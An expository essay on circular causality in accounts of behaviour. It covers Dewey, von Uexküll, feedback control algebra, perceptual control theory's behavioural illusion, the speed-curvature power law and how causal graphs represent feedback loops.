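# Circular causality, action–perception loops and purpose in accounts of intelligent behaviour

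## Linear and circular accounts of behaviour

In circular causality, a variable affects others that in turn affect it. In the study of intelligent behaviour, the main example is the action–perception loop: an agent's actions change what it senses, which shapes its next actions. Since the late nineteenth century, psychologists, biologists, engineers and philosophers have contrasted this idea with the linear causal model, in which causes run one way, from input through processing to output. ("Linear" here refers to direction, not proportionality.) Several traditions have taken up the idea of circular causality. Cybernetics studies control and communication in animals and machines, and control theory is its engineering relative. Dynamical cognitive science describes cognition as change over time in variables that influence one another, and enactivism grounds the mind in the activity by which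 living things maintain themselves. Many people in these traditions also hold that purpose is a property of such loops.

A cyclist in a gusty crosswind shows how the two descriptions differ. In the linear description, a gust from the left tips the bicycle to the right, the rider senses the tilt, the nervous system works out a correction, and the arms turn the handlebars to the right, which brings the wheels back under the rider's weight. This is accurate, but the circular description adds that turning the handlebars changes the tilt, and so changes what the rider senses a fraction of a second later, while the wind also keeps changing. After the first moment, the tilt the rider responds to is partly the result of earlier steering. The rider has to keep making corrections because a bicycle is unstable at low speed and only marginally stable at high speed. *Some effects of crosswind on the lateral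 dynamics of a bicycle* (2018) reports that crosswind reduced stability further in simulations combining a simple bicycle model with rider-control settings taken from experiments.

### The one-way chain

Behaviourism, the school that confined psychology to observable behaviour, offered the plainest version of the linear account. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, John B. Watson (1913) wanted a science in which "given the stimuli the response can be predicted", and the stimuli could likewise be predicted from the response. He admitted that this formula was crude, and illustrated it with his field study of birds on the Tortugas. He could not control the birds' food, light or social life there, but he could partly control their reactions by using the nest and the egg as stimuli. The formula suits work of this kind, in which an experimenter sets an input, records an output and looks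 for a regularity. Watson did not deny that animals alter their surroundings, and he began from the observation that organisms adjust themselves to their environment, but his scheme left out the effect of a response on the next stimulus.

From the 1950s on, cognitive science put inner processing back between stimulus and response but largely kept their order. In this account, perception supplies a description of the world, thought uses it to make a plan, and the motor system carries out the plan. Critics call this the "classical sandwich", with cognition as the filling. LibreTexts' *Horizontal Layers of Control* describes the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who saw the sandwich as a series of processing layers that keep sensing and acting apart. From the 1980s, he built robots with more direct links between the two.

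Behaviourists and cognitive scientists disagreed about almost everything inside the head, but they shared an assumption about perception and action. According to the philosopher Susan Hurley (2001), in *Perception and Action*, the traditional view assumes that causes flow mainly one way between perception and action, and that each is merely a means to the other. On Hurley's analysis, behaviourism gives up the means–end assumption but keeps the one-way flow. Ecological psychology, which studies perception through the opportunities for action that surroundings offer, does the reverse. Hurley proposes giving up both assumptions.

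The contrast between linear and circular accounts is easy to overstate, because diagrams of information processing often include an arrow that runs from action back through the world to perception. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a theorist may ignore that arrow while explaining what happens between input and output.

### Dewey's circuit and von Uexküll's circle

The American philosopher John Dewey made the best-known early attack on the chain in 1896, before behaviourism, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology*. He criticised the reflex arc, a model psychologists had borrowed from physiology, in which a path runs from sense organ to nervous centre to muscle. In a stock example, a child sees a candle, reaches for it, feels the burn and pulls back. The light is the stimulus to reaching, and the burn is the stimulus to withdrawing.

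Dewey granted that this is a rough practical description, but argued that the sequence begins with the child looking, rather than with a sensation of light. Movements of the eyes, head and body determine the quality of what the child sees. The child keeps looking while reaching, so sight guides the hand. Reaching also keeps the eyes on the candle, because if they wander, the child starts doing something else with the arm. The burn is part of the same activity and changes what the child sees into a light that hurts on contact. The child can learn from the pain only because it enters the same circuit as the seeing and reaching.

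Dewey made the same argument about a loud, unexpected noise, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin had analysed as stimulus, then attention, then flight. A noise is a different experience for someone reading, someone hunting and someone keeping watch on a lonely night, so what the person was already doing partly determines what the stimulus is. Hearing also takes muscular work, in the posture of the head and the tension of the ear muscles. Running away is part of the same experience rather than a separate event, because the sound keeps the person running and the person runs to escape it. Dewey concluded that psychologists were looking at "a circuit, not an arc".

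A defender of the chain can reasonably answer the argument so far by laying the circuit out in time. An eye movement now affects the image on the retina a moment later, which then affects the arm, and every link is ordinary one-way causation. Dewey's further claim is harder to fit into this account. He held that stimulus and response are "teleological distinctions": they name the parts that events play in reaching or maintaining an end, and the same event can play either part. A child whom bright lights have sometimes rewarded and sometimes burnt will hesitate, and for this child the question of whether to reach is the same as the question of what sort of light this is. Dewey thought that sensation and movement separate into stimulus and response only when action is interrupted in this way. A psychologist who reads the division back into smooth, practised action mistakes a result of the process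 for one of its components.

None of this rests on an experiment, and Dewey mixes claims about how an activity feels with claims about what causes what, which are separate matters. He also has no measure of how far an act falls short of its goal. Still, Dong and Chen (2022) note in *Deweyan Reflex Arc* that cognitive scientists continue to draw on Dewey's paper.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1926), in *Theoretical Biology*, presented a similar idea as a diagram, which he called the functional circle. A feature of an object acts on the animal's receptors, and a perceiving part of the nervous system passes the effect to an acting part. The animal's effectors, such as its limbs or jaws, then act on the same object. He described the circle as "in principle always closed". For the highest animals he added a second circle inside the nervous system, running from the acting part back to the perceiving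 part, so that the animal's own movements contribute to what it perceives.

His most famous case is the tick, which he described in a later popular book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (von Uexküll, 1934). A tick waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off, and then lets go. If it lands in hair, the touch of the hair replaces the smell and starts the tick running about. When it feels warmth at a bare patch of skin, it stops running and starts boring in. Each act removes the cue that set it off. Von Uexküll conceded that a physiologist could call this three reflexes in a row, but he said that this leaves unexplained why these three features, out of the hundreds that a mammal presents, matter to the tick.

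That is a question about what matters to an animal, and von Uexküll took it to show that animals are subjects and not machines. Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, stresses this hostility to the "machine theory" of life. Later writers nevertheless count von Uexküll among the forerunners of cybernetics, whose founders readily saw the same kind of circle in machines.

### The vocabulary of feedback

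Suppose a room heater runs at a fixed 3 kilowatts, and each kilowatt keeps the room 5 degrees warmer than the air outside. This is an open loop because the heater warms the room, but the room's temperature has no effect on the heater. When it is 5°C outside, the room settles at 20°C. If the outside air falls to −5°C, the room falls to 10°C.

A thermostat closes the loop, because the output now affects the later input. The *controlled variable* is the room's temperature, the quantity that the system keeps near some value. The *reference value* is the setting on the dial, here 20°C. The cold outside is a *disturbance*, an influence on the controlled variable other than the system's own output. The thermostat subtracts the sensed temperature from the reference value, and the difference is the error. Many household thermostats just switch the heating on and off, but a simple proportional one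 follows the rule

heating = gain × (20 − room temperature).

*Gain* is how strongly the output responds to error. Solving this rule together with the 5 degrees per kilowatt gives the temperatures at which the room settles:

| Heater | 5°C outside | −5°C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop, fixed at 3 kW | 20.0°C | 10.0°C |
| Closed loop, gain of 1 kW per degree | 17.5°C | 15.8°C |
| Closed loop, gain of 10 kW per degree | 19.7°C | 19.5°C |

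The open-loop heater does best on the day its setting was chosen for and much the worst on the colder day. In *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*, Antsaklis (2011) explains that engineers use closed loops because of this kind of uncertainty. However, Marken notes in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that the higher a control system's gain, meaning its total response to error around the loop, the more slowly it must act to work properly. A powerful heater that reacts at once to a delayed temperature reading will overshoot, and the room will swing between too hot and too cold.

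The thermostat works by *negative feedback*, which acts to reduce the difference between the sensed value and the reference value. If its wiring were reversed, so that a room above 20°C got more heat, the feedback would be positive, and a small deviation would grow until the heater reached its limit. Positive feedback also causes the howl of a microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker. A closed loop is therefore a control system only if its feedback is negative.

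The last two terms come from mathematics. A *dynamical system* is a set of variables that change over time according to a rule based on their current values. The room and thermostat form one, since the present temperature determines the heating, and the two together determine how fast the temperature changes. With 5°C outside and the higher gain, the room drifts towards 19.7°C whether it starts at 10°C or 25°C. That temperature is an *attractor*, a state towards which the system moves from nearby starting points. An attractor is different from a goal. The thermostat is set to 20°C but the room settles at 19.7°C, and a cup of coffee also settles at a fixed temperature without any sensor, reference value or control.

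The same terms apply to the cyclist. The controlled variable is the tilt, the disturbance is the wind and the output is the steering. The reference value is roughly upright on a straight road and a particular angle of lean in a bend. Nobody outside the rider sets this value, and much of the argument about purpose concerns where such values come from.

### Two meanings of circular causality

Lancaster University's glossary entry *Circular (or non-linear) causality* covers both the thermostat and the case in which a brain-wide state such as attention influences the individual neurons that produce it. These are different relations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other, but writers often move between them without saying so.

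The thermostat and the cyclist are examples of circular causality between agent and environment. The cyclist's steering and the bicycle's tilt are separate quantities, so an experimenter can disturb either one, by jamming the handlebars or shoving the bicycle, and observe the effect on the other a little later.

In *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) usually use "circular causality" to mean a relation between a whole and its parts, in which the parts jointly produce a pattern that constrains what each part does. When two systems keep affecting each other, they call this continuous reciprocal causation. Their thesis goes well beyond the claim that steering alters tilt. They argue that the coupling of perception and action rests mainly on the whole–part relation, within an organism that maintains itself.

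Whole–part circularity is also the more disputed of the two. Critics object that influence from the whole down to its parts either requires forces unknown to physics or adds nothing to what the parts already do. Fuchs (2020), in *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind*, answers that the whole exerts no extra force; its organisation selects some behaviours of the parts and blocks others. Iron left in damp air binds oxygen irreversibly and rusts, whereas iron within the large haemoglobin molecule takes up oxygen and releases it again, as breathing requires. The example shows that arrangement matters, but it does not show a loop like the cyclist's, because the state of the whole at any instant is the arrangement of its parts, and no one can alter that state without altering the arrangement. Fuchs comes close to accepting this when he calls the relation one of implication and denies that it is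 external causation. A version that spreads over time is easier to defend. In an audience clapping in unison, each person adjusts the next clap to a common beat that consists only of everyone's previous claps.

### Three claims that often travel together

Arguments for circular accounts tend to conflate claims about how common loops are, how to study them, and what intelligence requires. One can accept one of these claims without accepting the next.

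The easiest claim to support is that loops are common in behaviour. Marken points out that people reliably bring a teacup to their lips although its weight changes with every sip, and that hardly any action would succeed twice if the actor did not offset such disturbances. Marken also makes the much stronger claim that all behaviour is control, but a dart's path cannot be corrected once it has left the hand. The body also regulates some things before any error exists. Vernon and colleagues discuss allostasis, in which the brain anticipates a need and prepares for it, for instance by sending more blood to a region in advance. Such prediction can be part of a larger loop, but it is not simply a reaction to error.

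The claim about method is that experiments and statistics designed for one-way chains produce wrong or uninformative results when applied to loops. Researchers can agree on the equations and still disagree about this claim. Since the 1940s, researchers on "manual control" have used feedback theory to study pilots and other operators, but have still treated the person as a device that converts a displayed error into a movement. Perceptual control theory, the view that organisms act to keep their perceptions at internally set reference values, uses the same mathematics but places the reference value inside the person. Its researchers therefore try to find out which perception the person is controlling, which manual-control researchers do not ask.

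The strongest claim is that intelligence or purpose is impossible without loops. In 1943 the founders of cybernetics tied purpose to feedback towards a goal, while enactivists tie it to the way living systems produce and maintain themselves. According to *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, Hurley's version is that perception is impossible without agency, and Hurley argues for this separately from the causal point that sensory input and motor output affect each other. The separation is sensible, because observing loops, however many, could not show that they are necessary. A system that perceived or reasoned well after learning only from recordings of a world on which it had never acted would be enough to refute the claim that they are.

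## How a feedback loop works and why it hides its causes

A little algebra shows why methods built for one-way chains can mislead researchers who apply them to loops. Let P be the perception, meaning the sensed value of the controlled variable, and let R be its reference value, O the system's output and D the disturbance. The proportional thermostat's rule then takes a general form:

O = G(R − P)

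Here G is the gain. The environment adds the effect of the output to the disturbance:

P = fO + D

Here f is the amount by which one unit of output changes the perception. O depends on P and P depends on O, so both equations have to hold at once. Substituting the first into the second gives P = fG(R − P) + D, and collecting the terms in P gives the value at which the loop settles:

P = (fGR + D)/(1 + fG)

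Putting that back into the first equation gives the output:

O = G(R − D)/(1 + fG)

With the thermostat's values of f = 5 degrees per kilowatt, R = 20, G = 1 and D = 5, the formula for P gives 17.5°C, as before.

The product fG is the loop gain. When it is large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so P is close to R and O is close to (R − D)/f, which does not depend on the gain G. The table shows this for R = 0 and D = 10.

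| Environment (f) | Organism (G) | Output | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | −4.95 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 100 | −4.98 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 50 | −2.49 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.83 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.43 | 7.14 |

In the first row, the loop gain is 100. Doubling G changes the output by only 0.5 per cent, while doubling f roughly halves it. In the last two rows, the loop is too weak to control anything, and doubling G raises the output by 71 per cent.

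### The behavioural illusion

Suppose an experimenter varies D, records O and plots O against D. The points fall on a straight line with slope −G/(1 + fG). At high loop gain this is almost exactly −1/f, which is a property of the environment, even though the line looks like a law of how the organism responds to the stimulus. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, called this the behavioural illusion. Marken, Kennaway and Gulrez (2022), in *Behavioral illusions*, define it as a regularity that seems to reflect how an organism functions but does not.

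The argument also holds for nonlinear relationships. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, let the organism and the environment each follow any smooth function, and found that at high loop gain the output follows the inverse of the environment's function, whatever the organism's function is. In one of his examples, a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head follows a passing bug by turning its head through the same angle as the bug moves. A linear cause-and-effect account would credit the bird's nervous system with a finely calibrated conversion of bug position into head position. The precision comes from geometry, because one degree of head movement shifts the image on the retina by exactly as much as one degree of bug movement. The conversion inside the bird could be crude and could vary from day to day. The linear account also has trouble explaining how the image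 on the retina causes the head to move, since a bird that tracks well keeps that image nearly still.

Powers also tested this point on people. A subject held a cursor level with a row of dots by moving a handle, while a computer pushed the cursor up and down at random. Powers then changed the link between handle and cursor so that the handle had a third as much effect near the centre of the screen as at the edges. The curve relating handle position to disturbance changed to match the inverse of the new link. Subjects controlled the cursor as well as before, typically keeping it within about 2 per cent of full scale, and most noticed no difference. In a harder version, the handle worked backwards near the centre. Some subjects complained that it was broken, but they skipped quickly across the reversed region and followed the predicted curve everywhere else.

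Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, describes a cyclist who brakes for a pedestrian and squeezes harder on a wet road than on a dry one. The cyclist seems to have become more responsive, although only the road has changed. The same reasoning applies to a common behaviourist experiment in which an animal gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If the animal is controlling its rate of food, pressing should rise in proportion to n, fall when the experimenter adds free food, and stop when the free food alone supplies the reference rate. Powers reports that experimenters had already seen all of this, except on very demanding schedules, where effort itself becomes a disturbance. On this account, changes in the animal's behaviour are not evidence that anything inside it has changed.

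However, the illusion hides less than Powers's more sweeping remarks suggest. Even at high gain, an experimenter can tell from the results that the subject is controlling something, and roughly at what value. In the table, doubling G still halves the remaining perception, and dividing output by perception in the first row gives −50, which is −G. An experimenter who could measure the remaining error precisely could therefore calculate the organism's gain. But the error is a hundredth of the size of the disturbance, and a real person's tremor and lapses of attention easily obscure it.

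### Kennaway's simulation

Correlations can mislead even more than slopes. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller whose output accumulates for as long as there is an error:

dO/dt = k(R − P), with P = O + D

The reference value was 0 and the gain k was 100, so the loop settled in about a hundredth of a second. The disturbance varied smoothly and randomly on a timescale of about a second. Kennaway ran the simulation for 1,000 simulated seconds, then calculated the correlation between each pair of variables.

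| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and perception | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Perception and disturbance | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No, only through perception | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in runs of this length. The only strong correlation is therefore between the two variables with no direct link, which are connected through a third variable that correlates with neither.

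The first number follows from the controller's equation. With R at 0, this is dO/dt = −kP, so the perception is proportional to the output's rate of change. A quantity that wanders up and down within limits has no overall correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes through any given level about as often on the way up as on the way down. For example, nobody can tell from the level of the tide alone whether it is coming in or going out.

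The strong correlation results from successful control, because the perception stays near zero only if the output is nearly the mirror image of the disturbance. The middle number, the correlation between perception and disturbance, reflects the variation that control fails to remove. Since output and perception are uncorrelated, this correlation must equal the standard deviation of the perception divided by that of the disturbance. In Kennaway's run the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the perception, so the correlation was 1/23.2, or 0.043. A better controller would make it smaller.

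Plotting the *rate of change* of the output against the perception would reveal a relation that the correlation coefficient misses, a perfect straight line with a slope of −100. Kennaway accepts the general point that such relations can be found, and discusses it using a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. Frequent measurements show this relation, but measurements spaced further apart than the time over which the voltage varies give a shapeless cloud of points, however many there are. Noise is another obstacle. When Kennaway hid a tenth of the disturbance's variance from the observer, the correlation between the perception and the sum of its measurable causes fell from 1 to 0.13, because the hidden part was about seven times the size of the perception's own variation.

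The zero correlation between output and perception also depends on the accumulating controller. In the proportional loop at the start of this section, with a fixed reference value, the output is always −G times the perception, so the two correlate perfectly unless noise hides the relation. Kennaway's result is still a counterexample to the rule that a direct cause must leave a correlation, which is a version of the faithfulness assumption used by many methods for inferring causal graphs.

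Intervening can also mislead. Kennaway imagines someone lighting a candle near a room thermostat. The candle warms the sensor, the furnace cuts back, and the rest of the room gets colder. An observer who knew about the furnace but not the thermostat might start looking for the part of the furnace that detects candles.

### People tracking a cursor

Powers had found the same pattern in people before Kennaway simulated it. In the cursor task, subjects could perceive the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. The handle's correlation was normally below 0.1 with the cursor and above 0.99 with the disturbance.

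Some feature of the cursor's movement other than its position, perhaps its speed or a brief jerk, could still have been driving the hand. Marken tested this without having to guess the feature, by repeating the same disturbance on two trials. If such a feature caused the hand movements, matching hand movements should go with matching cursor movements. The hand movements were nearly identical on the two trials, but the cursor movements were not. *Stimulus-Response vs. Control* (Marken, 2014) reports that in an online version with a mouse, the two sets of mouse movements typically correlate at about 0.99, while the correlation between the two sets of cursor movements is usually near zero and rarely above 0.3.

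Memory does not seem to explain why people make matching mouse movements when the same disturbance repeats. Marken invites sceptics to close their eyes during the repeat and try to reproduce their earlier movements. The two sets of movements then no longer match, and the cursor drifts far from the target.

Marken calls it a paradox that the cursor, the only possible cause of the hand movements, appears not to cause them. According to the description of the online version, the cursor does move the hand, but the hand's simultaneous effect on the cursor masks this. The masking explanation is better, because a simple control model performing the same task also produces matching outputs from mismatched inputs, and in the model the input certainly drives the output. The cursor traces from two trials differ mostly by small random errors, which the loop corrects as they arise. The total correction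 stays the same because it has to cancel the same disturbance. Repeating the disturbance many times and averaging the cursor traces should in principle remove the random part and leave the small, consistent error to which the person was responding. Marken's experiments therefore show that a researcher cannot find the cause by correlating raw stimulus and response, but not that the stimulus has no effect.

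### The speed–curvature power law

The most contested use of the behavioural illusion concerns how people draw curves. People slow down in tight bends. When they draw an ellipse, their speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the radius of the circle that best fits the path at that point, so the hand moves about twice as fast where the radius is eight times as large. Researchers have reported similar relations in walking, eye movements and crawling fly larvae, and many take this "one-third power law" as a clue to how nervous systems plan movement.

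Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, argue that it is no such clue. Their case begins with the way researchers calculate the radius from recorded movements. The usual formula is r = v³/a, where a is a quantity called affine velocity, which combines the velocity and acceleration of the moving point. Rearranging gives

v = r^(1/3) × a^(1/3)

This is true of any curved movement. Researchers usually fit speed to radius alone and leave out the variable a. If a is unrelated to the radius, the fit gives an exponent of exactly 1/3. Otherwise, the exponent is off by an amount that Marken and Shaffer can calculate. They conclude that the law is a product of the analysis and provides no information about how people produce movements.

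Myrka Zago and colleagues replied that the equation is an identity, which holds however people move and so cannot explain why they move in one way rather than another. Taylor (2018), in *Comments on Marken and Shaffer*, points out that observed exponents are often near 0.33 but sometimes far from it, and objects that putting *a* back into the analysis leaves only the tautology that speed equals speed. A dot moving around an ellipse at constant speed shows why the critics are right on this point. Its exponent is zero because its speed does not depend on the radius, yet it satisfies the identity because *a* rises in the bends to compensate. The identity therefore allows any exponent. The finding to explain is that people drawing ellipses keep *a* nearly constant when they could do otherwise.

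Marken and Shaffer's second argument is closer to the original idea of the illusion. They asked a person to move a cursor in an ellipse with a mouse while a computer disturbed the cursor. In a typical 30-second trial, the cursor's path had an exponent of 0.3, close to the law's 1/3. The mouse movements that produced it had an exponent of 0.05, and the correlation between mouse and cursor was only 0.53. So the result a person controls can follow the law even when the movements that produce it do not. This supports the control account, but it also undercuts the first argument, because the same identity applies to the mouse and did not force its exponent close to 1/3.

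Why people would want a cursor to slow down in the bends still needs explaining. Taylor thought the law probably results from people controlling some perception, and complained that Marken and Shaffer had not pursued the idea. They replied that people may control affine velocity, or something close to it, and cited an earlier experiment in which people adjusted a moving spot of light until its speed looked uniform, and settled on exponents near 0.33. If people do control something like affine velocity, the law would provide information about them after all.

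Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), in *Biological kinematics*, review neural and biomechanical explanations alongside Marken and Shaffer's and find no consensus on the mechanism. They also identify a different statistical problem. A standard filter for smoothing recordings can produce an exponent of about one-third from simulated ellipses drawn at constant speed, and so can ordinary regression when the data are noisy. Some published confirmations may therefore be spurious. But when Fraser and colleagues used methods that avoid these errors to reanalyse ellipses drawn by 14 people, the exponent was still about one-third.

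The exponent changes for other shapes. According to *The relationship between speed and curvature differs in autistic and non-autistic tracing*, the relation is steeper for spirals and shallower for rounded squares. *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory-guided trajectories* (2025) reports that when people draw complex figures from memory without seeing their hand, speed depends more steeply on curvature and levels off on the gentlest curves. Fraser and colleagues note that a model in which people move as smoothly as possible predicts a range of exponents, including 0.330 for an ellipse. So the approximate law for ellipses seems real, but the exponent is not always one-third.

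*Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* describes a robot arm that followed a target moving around an ellipse at constant speed. When the target was slow, the arm stayed close to the target's speed. At the highest speed tested, the arm slowed in the bends and its movement fitted the one-third law, although the target's did not. At least in this robot, the law appeared when the control system could no longer keep up with the target.

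### Delay and oscillation

Delay is one reason control systems fail to keep up. The algebra at the start of this section gives the values at which a loop settles, but doesn't establish whether it settles at all. Powers examined what happens when a theorist calculates a loop in turns, with the organism responding to the present input, the environment then producing the next input, and so on. A defender of the one-way chain does the same when answering Dewey by laying the circuit out in time.

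With f = 2, G = 50, R = 0 and D = 10, the perception starts at 10 and the organism responds with an output of −500. That makes the next perception −990, the next output 49,500 and the perception after that 99,010. Powers found that a loop calculated one step at a time like this settles only if the loop gain is smaller than 1, which is too weak for useful control.

The remedy is to let the output move only part of the way towards its calculated value on each turn. The best fraction is 1/(1 + fG), here 1/101, which takes the output from 0 to the algebraic answer of −4.95 in one move and keeps it there. With a smaller fraction, the output approaches that value gradually. With a somewhat larger one, it overshoots and swings back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles. At 2/101 it alternates between 0 and −9.9 forever. So a defender of the chain can treat the loop as a sequence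 of steps in time and get the right answer, but only by including how fast the output can change.

Many loops also have a delay between output and perception, like the late temperature reading that makes a powerful heater overshoot. Kennaway added a delay of λ seconds to the accumulating controller's loop and reports that the loop is stable only if k is below about 1/λ. (The exact limit is π/(2λ).) At k = 100, a delay of 0.02 seconds makes the loop unstable.

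At the limit, negative feedback in effect becomes positive feedback. An accumulating output lags the error that drives it by a quarter of a cycle. If the delay adds another quarter, each correction arrives half a cycle late, when the error has changed sign, and pushes the perception further in the direction it has already moved. The loop then oscillates with a period of four times the delay.

Delay therefore limits how accurate control can be. Suppose a person takes a fifth of a second to respond to what they see. By Kennaway's rule of thumb, k can then be no more than about 5. For a slowly changing disturbance, the remaining error is roughly the disturbance's rate of change divided by k, so this person's errors would be 20 times as large as the simulated controller's.

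The behavioural illusion weakens when disturbances are fast. Powers's disturbances were slow, with almost nothing faster than one cycle every five seconds, and practised subjects had a loop gain of at least 30. With faster disturbances the effective loop gain falls, G stops cancelling out, and the output begins to show the properties of the person again. Powers acknowledges that engineers study this faster range to find the limits of performance, but restricts the analysis to slower changes. An experimenter can use slow disturbances to find out what someone is controlling, and fast ones to learn more about how they control it. Even with fast disturbances, raw correlations are a poor guide. When Kennaway made the disturbance vary ten times faster than the accumulating controller could settle, the output responded only weakly, and its correlation with the perception driving it was still zero.

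## Whether causal graphs can represent loops

Researchers who infer causes from data typically compare whole patterns of dependence, not just raw correlations, with a causal graph. This is usually a *directed acyclic graph*, in which nodes are variables, an arrow means that one variable directly influences another, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point.

Two assumptions connect the graph to the data. Under the *Markov condition*, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects, given the values of its direct causes. *Faithfulness* adds the converse, that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Kennaway summarises them as "no correlation without causation" and "no causation without correlation".

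Together, these assumptions allow an algorithm to orient some arrows from data alone. If X influences Y and Y influences W, then X and W correlate, but not among cases with the same value of Y. Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that the reversed chain implies the same independence, as does a graph in which Y influences both X and W. A graph in which X and W both influence Y is easier to recognise, because X and W are unrelated overall but correlate among cases with the same value of Y. The PC algorithm, the classic procedure of this kind, uses such differences.

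The faithfulness assumption rules out causes whose effects cancel exactly. This is usually reasonable, since two separate routes would balance exactly only by coincidence. That reasoning doesn't apply to a control system, because the loop works by making the output cancel the disturbance.

### Unrolling a loop in time

An acyclic graph cannot contain a loop between output and perception. The simplest reply, also open to Dewey's critics, is to lay the loop out in time by giving each variable a separate node for each moment. No arrow then points into the past, and the loop becomes a chain that repeats for as long as the system runs. Statisticians have drawn such graphs, called dynamic Bayesian networks, for decades.

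In *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Kalinin (2026) defends this reply for physical systems in which influences take time to travel. In such systems, a cycle among variables at a single instant is an artefact of leaving time out. This successfully answers the claim that feedback violates ordinary causation.

Argolo (2026), writing about medicine in *Feedback loops and circular causality*, calls the ban on cycles a "philosophical straitjacket" and objects that an unrolled graph can grow without limit and lose the compact form of the loop. Size is a weak objection, since two successive moments are enough to specify a repeating pattern. Argolo has a fair point about form, because a drawing of glucose and insulin with an arrow each way shows the regulation at a glance. However, Argolo recovers cyclic graphs of the heartbeat and the menstrual cycle from simulated time series, which are the data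 that unrolling needs.

Such data are often missing, which is the main drawback of unrolling. If someone records Kennaway's accumulating controller, with a gain of 100 and a reference value of 0, every millisecond, the output changes between readings by −0.1 times the perception. A regression of the next output on the present output and perception would recover the gain. The PC algorithm would do worse with the same recordings, because it begins by deleting the link between any two variables that show no overall correlation, and the perception has almost none with the next output. If readings come once a minute, the loop has already settled by the time of each reading, so the data don't show the steps that the unrolled graph describes.

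Surveys and single blood samples are usually in this position, with one reading per case. Kalinin argues that equilibrium erases the direction of influence rather than just hiding it. Ni shows why in a linear model, where changing how fast each variable adjusts alters the path to equilibrium but not the equilibrium itself, provided the system still settles. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a settled system's data which dynamics produced them.

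### Loops as simultaneous equations

The alternative is to allow cycles and require all the equations to hold at once, as in the algebra for the thermostat. A *structural causal model* gives each variable an equation in terms of its direct causes, and an intervention replaces that equation with a fixed value. Without cycles, the equations can be solved in order, causes first, so there is always exactly one solution. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) show in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* that a model with cycles may have no solution or several, and that an intervention can leave a model that had one solution with none.

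The accumulating controller is a case of this. When it has settled, it satisfies

O = O + k(R − P)

P = O + D

The only solution is P = R and O = R − D. Holding ice against the sensor of a thermostat of this type fixes P below R. This intervention replaces the second equation, but the first still requires R − P to be zero, so the equations have no solution. Physically, the heating keeps rising until it reaches its limit, so the loop has no equilibrium for the equations to describe.

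A system may never reach its solution, even if that solution is unique. Ni's two-variable example, X = aY + noise and Y = bX + noise, has a unique solution unless ab = 1. If the variables adjust in turn, they converge on it only if ab lies between −1 and 1. The loop with f = 2 and G = 50 has ab = −100, so it diverges when the variables adjust in turn, as Powers found, but settles if both adjust continuously at the same rate, even though the cyclic model is the same in both cases.

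A researcher cannot estimate the equations one at a time. The noise in X affects Y through the loop, so an ordinary regression of X on Y generally gives the wrong value for a. An experiment that fixes X avoids this problem because it removes the effect of Y on X, and Y then responds to X with the coefficient b.

### Simon's causal ordering

In 1953 Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a way to work out which quantities determine which others from a set of equations and a list of the quantities that come from outside the system. The result depends on the list as well as the equations. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, give the example of a thermometer whose reading equals the temperature of the room. That equation alone doesn't show which quantity determines the other.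 If the temperature comes from outside the system, it determines the reading. But if the thermometer were broken and someone adjusted the heating to match it, the reading would come from outside and would determine the temperature.

The standard example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, once the water level has stopped changing. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, reduces it to three equations:

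outflow = inflow

outflow = drain area × √pressure

pressure = gravity × depth

The inflow, the drain area and gravity are set outside the model, which leaves outflow, pressure and depth to explain. Simon's method finds the smallest set of equations with no more unknowns than equations, solves it, and substitutes the results into the remaining equations. If several equations have to be solved together, their variables form a cluster with no causal order among them.

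Let the inflow be 12, the drain area 2 and gravity 10, in arbitrary units. The first equation has one unknown, so it gives an outflow of 12. The drain equation then gives a pressure of (12/2)² = 36, and the last equation gives a depth of 3.6. The causal order at equilibrium therefore runs from inflow to outflow to pressure to depth. The drain area directly affects the pressure, and gravity directly affects the depth.

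While the bath is filling, the causal order is reversed. Depth creates pressure, pressure drives the outflow, and the outflow lowers the depth. The two orders apply to different questions, and the equilibrium order correctly predicts the lasting effect of a change. If someone doubles the drain area to 4, water rushes out faster at first, but the depth and pressure then fall until the outflow again matches the tap at 12. The pressure settles at 9 and the depth at 0.9. Moving the bath to the Moon, as Blom and colleagues suggest, would change only the depth.

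### Perfect adaptation

The outflow responds temporarily to a lasting change and then returns to its original value, which Blom and Mooij (2021) call *perfect adaptation* in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*. They find the same behaviour in a simple model of a viral infection, where a larger supply of cells for the virus to infect raises the number of infected cells only temporarily. The immune response can be steady at only one number of infected cells, so the extra supply eventually strengthens the immune response instead.

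Blom and Mooij test for perfect adaptation without simulation by comparing two graphs, one for the system while it is changing and one for its equilibrium. If a path leads from the outside influence to a variable in the first graph but not in the second, the variable adapts perfectly. The test assumes that a path in the changing system always produces some response, which is a form of faithfulness. This moves the faithfulness assumption from the equilibrium data, where control systems violate it, to the period before equilibrium.

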